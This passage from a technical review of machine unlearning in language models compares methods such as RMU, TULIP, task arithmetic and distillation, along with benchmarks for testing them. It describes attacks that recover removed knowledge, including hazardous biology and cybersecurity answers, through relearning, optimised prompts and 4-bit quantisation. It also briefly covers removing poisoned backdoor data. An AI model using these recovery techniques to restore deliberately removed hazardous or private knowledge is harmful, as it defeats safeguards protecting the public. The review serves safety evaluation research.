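where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation for the same text, u is a random direction and c is a length. The first term moves activations for the forget set to an arbitrary point, and the second keeps all others where they were. Asked about Basil, the model's later layers receive numbers with no connection to the question, so the likely result is an incoherent answer.

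*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer chooses separately where to measure the activations and which layers to update. Developers commonly measure at layer 7 and update layers 5, 6 and 7. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this loss has a definite end point, because its gradient is proportional to h − c·u, the difference between the activation and its target, and becomes zero when the two match.

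The direction u has no meaning, but it has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method that used a new random direction at every step. The model failed to unlearn because successive updates pushed the activations towards conflicting targets and undid each other.

RMU is sensitive to its settings. When *REVS* (2024) adapted it to remove private data from one Llama 3 model, the best value of c was 1 for social security numbers and 1,000 for email addresses. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes one fix, Adaptive RMU, which makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activation. This lets the method work at later layers too.

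Other recent versions change the target. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) mainly moves the parts of the activation that matter most for the forget set. LUNAR steers activations towards those that normally lead to a refusal, so the model would decline to discuss Basil instead of producing nonsense. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids the directions in which activations vary most, because later training can easily reverse changes in those directions.

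### A different layer for each token

All these versions act at one layer for the whole forget set. Kim and colleagues tested whether a single layer is enough, using one model fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors and another that had not trained on ten of them. They copied an activation from the first model into the same layer of the second, then ran the second model's remaining layers. This raised the second model's accuracy on answers about those ten authors from 61% to 100%.

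This result is almost inevitable when the copied activation comes from the last layer, because hardly any computation remains. But copying from an intermediate layer was often enough, and the earliest layer that worked varied widely between tokens. The first model evidently computed some tokens at much earlier layers than others. A method that acts at a fixed layer may therefore be too late for some facts.

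TULIP, their method, estimates that layer separately for each token. It applies the model's output layer directly to every intermediate activation and finds the first layer from which the correct token stays in first place. There it minimises

cos²(h, w)

where w is the output layer's vector for the token and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. The minimum is zero, when h and w are perpendicular. At that point the activation gives no support to "Kuwait" but doesn't count against it either, whereas ascent would keep lowering its score. A second term keeps activations for retained text close to the originals at every layer.

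In Kim and colleagues' tests, TULIP usually came closer to the reference model than RMU or NPO did. But its loss, as defined, covers every token in an answer, including those the reference model would also predict, so TULIP still relies on the retain term to protect ordinary phrases.

### Subtracting a fine-tuned weight difference

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) showed that developers can remove some behaviours by subtraction. They fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, then calculate

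τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtraction with λ = 1 lowers it to 0.47. The original applications were broad, such as reducing toxic language or removing a whole task. To remove information about Basil, a developer would train the copy on his biography.

The method is closely related to gradient ascent. After one step of plain gradient descent, τ is −η times the gradient, so subtracting τ is exactly one step of ascent. Over many steps the two methods differ, because the fine-tuning gradients shrink as the copy learns the text, which limits the size of τ. The developer then controls the strength of the subtraction by choosing λ.

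Subtracting τ has a drawback when the model already predicts the unwanted text well. The gradients on that text are small from the start, so τ may consist largely of other things the copy learned, such as the style of a biography or the question-and-answer format, and subtracting it would damage those too. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its weights, so changes can interact in ways simple arithmetic doesn't predict. Even if adding τ teaches a model Basil's birthplace, subtracting τ may not remove it. Eldan and Russinovich also trained a copy on the unwanted text, but they subtracted the copy's scores and trained on the resulting labels, which avoids this particular problem.

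### Editing or zeroing located weights

If a model stores a fact in a few weights, a developer could change only those. Knowledge editing replaces one association with another, for example by linking Basil to Lisbon. Xu and colleagues accept such an edit as evidence that the old association is gone only to the extent that tests have looked for it. REVS edits the model so that sensitive tokens rank lower among its possible outputs. Some recent versions of ascent and NPO use Fisher information, a measure of how strongly each weight affects the predictions on a text, to choose which weights to update.

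The most drastic method is to set weights to zero, which *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* tested on the Pythia models. It ranked the weights by how much each had helped to lower the loss on memorised texts. Zeroing the top-ranked weights stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from completing the texts, even when the ranking came from as early as step 2,000, but rankings from later in training required zeroing only a tenth as many weights. Most of these weights were in the attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, switching off a single attention head was enough to stop the model from completing the texts.

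The head in that last result probably takes part in a general process for reciting text, since one head is unlikely to hold the contents of dozens of unrelated passages. Switching it off might therefore also stop the model from quoting a poem or a licence that the developer wants to keep. The researchers checked for side effects on texts the model had not memorised, which would not reveal this problem. They also measured success by exact completion, so a similar edit for Basil could stop the model from reciting his biography but leave it able to name his birthplace.

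### Damage to related knowledge

Other knowledge also depends on the weights that a method changes. When Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove knowledge of ten invented authors, accuracy fell sharply on both the removed authors and the other invented ones. Accuracy on real authors fell less, and general knowledge hardly changed. They also warn that unlearning biographies can make a model answer questions about Barack Obama incorrectly. Models generalise when they unlearn as well as when they learn, so a model trained not to answer a question about one person can learn not to answer questions about people in general.

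Zhao and colleagues quantify this overlap for linear regression, where the damage to a retained example is proportional to its cross-leverage with the forget set. Cross-leverage is high when the example and the forget set share features. Developers can estimate it before unlearning to identify forget sets that will be hard to remove without damaging retained examples.

One way to limit the damage is to remove the harmful part of each update. Suppose g is the update for the forget set and q is the gradient of the retain loss. The developer replaces g with

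g − ((g · q) / (q · q)) q

which is perpendicular to q, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss almost unchanged. If g is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), the new update is (0, 4). *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a related projection and removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU with slightly less damage to general knowledge. But projection can't separate what the two sets share completely. If g had been (3, 0), nothing would remain of the update, and the model would keep the unwanted text.

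The wording of the forget set also affects how much it shares with other data. Many TOFU questions ask for an author's name in nearly the same words: "What is the full name of the author born in...". A method that trains on this question for Basil can lower its loss by disrupting the answer pattern, which the model also needs for the other 190 authors. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) rewrote the forget questions in varied sentence structures before unlearning. The models then forgot the targeted facts faster and lost less general performance.

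## Tests of whether unlearned data is gone

To check whether unlearning worked, researchers usually test the model on a standard benchmark. They can also disturb its weights, for example with a little further training, and see whether the removed knowledge comes back. Many methods do well on benchmarks but badly when the weights are disturbed. Tests that use further training can also mislead, because the training may teach the model things it never knew.

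### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP score

TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, follows the strict definition of unlearning most closely because it includes a reference model that never trained on the removed authors. For each question, testers compute a truth ratio, which compares the probability the model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong ones. Forget quality is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the reference model follow the same distribution. A value near zero means the models clearly differ, but a high value means only that the test found no difference. A second score, model utility, measures how well the unlearned model answers other questions.

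MUSE, which uses books and news articles, also includes a retrained model. Yoon and colleagues point out in their paper on the term "unlearning" that only some of MUSE's scores use that model. The privacy leakage score compares how well membership inference works on the unlearned and retrained models. The scores for recall of passages and facts measure how much the unlearned model's answers overlap with the originals, and less overlap counts as better, whatever the retrained model would score.

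WMDP is a set of four-choice questions about hazardous subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It doesn't include a model retrained without the hazardous data for comparison. Instead, unlearning counts as successful if accuracy is near 25%, the level of guessing, and the model keeps its general knowledge. Researchers usually check general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

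### Scores in 2026

Kim and colleagues compared six methods on TOFU using Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows forget quality, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 2 authors removed | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| LUNAR | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| TULIP | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

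Larger removals are harder, but scores also decline because the test becomes much more sensitive as the number of questions grows, from 40 for two authors to 400 for 20. If the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions were 0.15 in every case, the p-value would be about 0.76 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. A score of 0.84 after removing two authors is therefore weak evidence of success, and TULIP's 0.72 after removing 20 is much stronger evidence. TULIP did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model, where it scored 0.16 on the largest removal and LUNAR scored 0.37.

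The best recent scores on WMDP look like complete success. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, one combination of existing techniques cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 57.6% to 20.2% on cybersecurity and from 64.0% to 22.1% on biology, while the model's MMLU score fell by at most 0.3 points.

### Good scores from suppressed answers

These scores show that the model has stopped giving the answers under the benchmark's conditions, but other conditions can produce a different result. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, measured how often an optimised prompt could get the right WMDP answer from a model before and after unlearning. RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly when the model only had to choose between the letters A to D. When it had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate for biology,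 but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

Membership inference can mislead in a different way, because a score well below chance can look like strong privacy while still revealing which texts were in the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B for 100 successive removal requests. A membership attack ranked forget-set texts above retained ones 70.8% of the time before unlearning and 23.2% of the time afterwards. Chance is 50%, and the reversed ranking would be correct 76.8% of the time, so the forget set was easier to pick out than before.

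Even a perfect match with the answers of a model retrained without the data does not show that the data is gone. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English model's predictions on both languages until the two models' predictions were nearly identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English model.

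All three models gave almost the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. No benchmark that scores only answers could have detected it.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A relearning test checks whether unlearned data remains in a model's weights. The simplest version trains the unlearned model on the forget set and measures how fast its performance returns, but the model may be learning the answers anew from that training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which various 20th-century events happened. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If accuracy on the held-out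 facts returns, the model must still have contained them.

They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. Each fifth of the facts had 157 questions. The researchers unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but retrained and tested in multiple-choice form, so that a method could not succeed by disrupting one format. They reported a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining)

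For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. With RMU, accuracy on the dates still returned to a high level after unlearning so severe that accuracy on other questions had dropped to 25%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model scores 68%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 37%. A rate of 88% then means a score of about 60%, which is 81% of the way from guessing to the original score, so most of the knowledge is still recovered.

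Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the first half of the layers had not changed. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

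In the main experiment, unlike with pretrained facts, the recovery rate for birthdays taught by ordinary fine-tuning was below 35%, not far above guessing, after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. It stayed high after RMU. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to undo. TOFU's fictional authors exist only in fine-tuning data, so a method that removes them may be much worse at removing something the model learned in pretraining.

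A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. A method could hide each fact separately, so that bringing back some would not bring back the others. The test also doesn't work for a general ability such as programming, because nobody can divide it into independent pieces.

### Whether the test teaches the answers

Relearning tests work only if the training questions don't give away the answers to the test questions. Feng and colleagues found that they sometimes do. They took Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved significantly, although it had never encountered those authors, presumably because it had learned patterns in how GPT-4 invents an author or writes a wrong option.

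To check how much knowledge survived unlearning, researchers can give the same extra training to a control model that never saw the forget set. Suppose that after this training the original model scores 80%, the unlearned model 60% and the control model 45%. Then only 15 points of the unlearned model's score can be attributed to surviving knowledge. If the control model had also scored 60%, the test would have found no evidence that any knowledge survived.

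Deeb and Roger ran this control for the random birthdays. A model that had never trained on any of them scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, so the training questions taught it very little about the others. Lee and colleagues' English-only model served the same purpose. So did the filtered model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment on removable weights, which learned biology far more slowly than a model altered after training. The objection therefore does not account for the results of tests that include this control, though it does weaken tests that lack it.

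For a fact learned in pretraining, the control is expensive because it requires pretraining a second model without that fact. Choosing independent facts is the cheaper substitute, but it becomes less reliable the more the facts are related.

Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to optimised prompts. A prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers behind a 55% score on WMDP's biology questions. This argument is weak on its own, because the earlier researchers fitted the prefix to fewer than ten questions, so it could not contain answers to the other thousand or more. Their better evidence is that a prefix fitted to a model trained on the test answers raised the score of a separate, ordinary model from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prefix can evidently raise the score of a model that has not unlearned anything, perhaps by improving how it handles the format.

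Relearning tests can also understate how much knowledge remains. Feng and colleagues found that knowledge usually returned after fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data. After unlearning with NPO, accuracy returned when they scored the model's choice of letter, but much less when they scored the probability of the answer's text.

### Relearning from harmless text

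Further training can restore unlearned material even when the training text comes from outside the forget set. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) used relearning text that gave no direct information about the test questions. In one experiment, a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. Feng and colleagues cite a test on hazardous biology in which a tiny amount of training on retained material raised a model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

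In their February 2026 study of relearning, Yoon and colleagues found that sharing sentence structure with the test questions matters more than covering a related subject in bringing back removed knowledge. They made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested whether it could give their full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

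Training on the second set recovered more names than training on the first with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first set recovered nothing, even though its questions contain Basil's full name. A few steps of training on the second set recovered the forgotten names. The second set does not contain those names, and nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from a birth date and a city, so the training cannot have taught the model the answer.

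The loss on individual words suggests why. Unlearning had raised the loss more on the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" than on the name itself. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then recovered the name too. The forgotten email addresses in Borkar and colleagues' study, which returned after training on text with overlapping tokens, may be a related case.

An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had found that training on closely related text caused the most recovery. Yoon and colleagues reran part of it and noticed that the related datasets were larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. Most of the difference disappeared when they used the same number of steps for every dataset and counted the best step for each. For Harry Potter, even the filler text "Lorem ipsum" caused about as much recovery as descriptions of the characters.

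Rewriting the forget questions before unlearning, which had reduced the damage to other knowledge, also largely prevented this recovery. After 50 unlearning steps with the rewritten questions, none of the names returned. But unlearning still did a lot of damage to other knowledge. The model's answers about authors it was meant to remember scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, up from 0.10 without rewriting but well below the perfect score of 1. TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so sentence structure may matter less for a forget set of ordinary prose.

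### Rounding the weights

Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. With 4 bits, each weight in a group can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for 8 bits. Suppose the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the rounding cancels the change. The 8-bit values would be only about 0.006 apart, so the change would survive rounding.

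*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that unlearned models tended to recover the forgotten knowledge on the MUSE benchmark when their weights were rounded to 4 bits, while 8-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones. Rounding to 4 bits also lowered the score for recalling news passages from 58.4 to 34.2 in the original model, which had unlearned nothing, so researchers should compare a rounded unlearned model with the rounded original.

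Rounding the weights involves no new text, so the objection about teaching does not apply. It also shows how small the changes made by some unlearning methods are. Methods that protect other knowledge by barely changing the weights are the most likely to fail this test. Kim and colleagues report that TULIP passed it.

### Damage that reverses and damage that doesn't

In the experiment with 100 removal requests, gradient ascent seemed to have destroyed Yi-6B. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 9.1% on the forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code, and from 65.5% to 6.2% on retained text. Brief training on the forget set then raised accuracy to 80.0% on that set and 65.0% on retained text.

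The first recovery is weak evidence on its own because the model trained on the same texts used in the test. The second is stronger evidence because the relearning data did not include the retained texts, so nearly all of the lost ability must still have been in the weights.

At six times the learning rate, both scores dropped to zero, and the same relearning brought them back to only about 2%. Accuracy before relearning gave little indication of whether the scores would recover, but the model's internal activations did. Xu and colleagues measured how far the activations had moved along their two main directions of variation, and the average distance was about 12 in the reversible case and 133 in the irreversible one.

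The researchers sort the outcomes by whether relearning restores the forget set and whether unlearning also damages other knowledge. The goal is a lasting loss that affects only the forget set. They found one apparent case, using a version of gradient difference that updates only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and relearning on retained text raised it only to 46.9%, but accuracy on retained text had also fallen by 9.6 points. The relearning data contained nothing from the forget set, whereas in the main experiments even a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, so the evidence supports little more than the researchers' own description of the loss as "seemingly irreversible".

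### Removing poisoned data

Poisoned training data can clearly show whether unlearning worked, because a model retrained without it would not have the planted behaviour. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on image classifiers whose training data contained either wrong labels or a small visual trigger linked to a wrong answer. Even though the tests assumed that the owner had already found all the poisoned images, how well unlearning repaired the model depended heavily on the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved accuracy on clean images when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled examples, but not 5,000.

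These were small image models, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models. A language model developer also has to find the poisoned documents among billions of others.

### Training against relearning

A method that passes one of these tests may fail another. In their survey, Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of evidence: the immediate effect on the target, resistance to deliberate recovery, and persistence through later updates. A claim that a method is robust should therefore be judged by which tests the method passed.

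One approach trains the model to resist fine-tuning that might undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduced forgetting when used in pretraining, can also make an unlearned model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. In Lee and colleagues' language and arithmetic experiments, both methods helped against weak relearning but lost much of their effect when relearning lasted 500 steps.

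Deeb and Roger tried many training settings on a model supplied by RepNoise's developers and recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) found that sharpness-aware minimisation gave inconsistent gains and often reduced general ability. A defence that only slows fine-tuning can look strong if the test trains too briefly or with poor settings.

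### Changes in minor directions

The May 2026 paper starts from where unlearning changes a model's activations. Most of the variation in activations lies along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. The researchers found that gradient ascent and similar methods mainly altered these directions, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. In a simplified linear model, the share that relearning reverses in direction k is about

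1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change in one direction, it will have reversed only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so the changes occur in the other directions. They tested it using Deeb and Roger's design, holding out one fifth of the facts. The table shows accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. "MLP Breaking" pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original directions, and "CIR" is an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient.

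| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The full combination kept accuracy close to guessing after relearning and reduced general knowledge only slightly, with MMLU falling from 65.1% to 64.7% in the cybersecurity test and to 64.5% in the biology test. It also worked on the historical dates, where relearning brought accuracy only to 30.9%, compared with 68.4% originally.

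Much of the resistance to relearning comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU hardly changed the relearned score, but adding it to CIR made a real difference. Removing random directions instead of the dominant ones gave a relearned score of 37.6% on cybersecurity, no better than CIR alone. In the biology test, removing only two directions made relearning easier than with CIR alone, while removing between four and 32 made it harder.

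The researchers did not test MCU against quantisation or adversarial prompts. Its theory also assumes that the relearning data shares its dominant directions with the forget set, so a different kind of test might recover data that this one did not.

### Distilling into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues' third model suggests a more thorough remedy. A network that starts from random weights and learns only to copy an unlearned model's outputs should acquire its behaviour without the hidden remnants. Training one model to copy another's output probabilities is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

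The researchers first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the unlearned model (the teacher) into a new network (the student) using unlabelled pretraining text. The text still included Korean, but the teacher's predictions on it contained little information for the student to copy. With all three unlearning methods tested, the student relearned the removed skill more slowly than the teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

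The result of distillation depends on how well the teacher unlearned. In the arithmetic test, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU's teacher scored 62% on the operations it should keep and 6.8% on those it should lose. Another method's teacher scored 80% and 1.3%, and its student was more robust. Distillation also provides no formal guarantee, because the student learns from a model that was trained on the forget set.

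Training a new network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. Distillation then trains the damaged network until it performs nearly as well as the teacher on the retained data. A larger α destroys more of the remnants but makes distillation take longer. Korean became noticeably harder to relearn at an α of 0.2, while multiplication and division needed an α of at least 0.55 for the same effect.

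At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. Developers needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires them to check all of it. For a large model, UNDO still adds far more computation than a short round of fine-tuning, unless the developer was already planning to distil the model.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. The researchers think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

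### Relearning after ordinary forgetting

The same kind of test could measure how much survives when a model forgets a text naturally. Researchers would insert marked texts, continue training until the model's advantage on them was gone, and then train it briefly on those texts and on comparable held-back ones. If the model learned the old texts in fewer steps, it had retained some trace of them. Insertion experiments already hold back such texts, so including a control that the model had never trained on would take almost no extra work.

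A "savings" test would check whether a model relearns the data faster than a model that never saw it. Early work on small networks used such tests, but the insertion experiments on language models relied on loss, accuracy and extraction. Bordt and colleagues, for example, tracked repeated benchmark questions until their accuracy advantage had disappeared. But Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also had no visible advantage in Korean, and it still relearned the language quickly.

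Ordinary forgetting may go deeper than unlearning by fine-tuning. In ordinary forgetting, the model receives many thousands of updates for other texts while weight decay shrinks the earlier updates, whereas unlearning may take only a few dozen steps and leave most weights nearly unchanged. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Duan and colleagues recovered apparently forgotten passages by adding noise to the weights, and Cao and colleagues saw lost facts return after unrelated training.

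Cao and colleagues came closest to a savings test by training models on the same facts in repeated cycles, but they showed how well the models retained the facts after relearning, not how quickly they relearned them. A direct test would compare how quickly a model relearns a forgotten fact with how quickly it learns a new one of equal difficulty.
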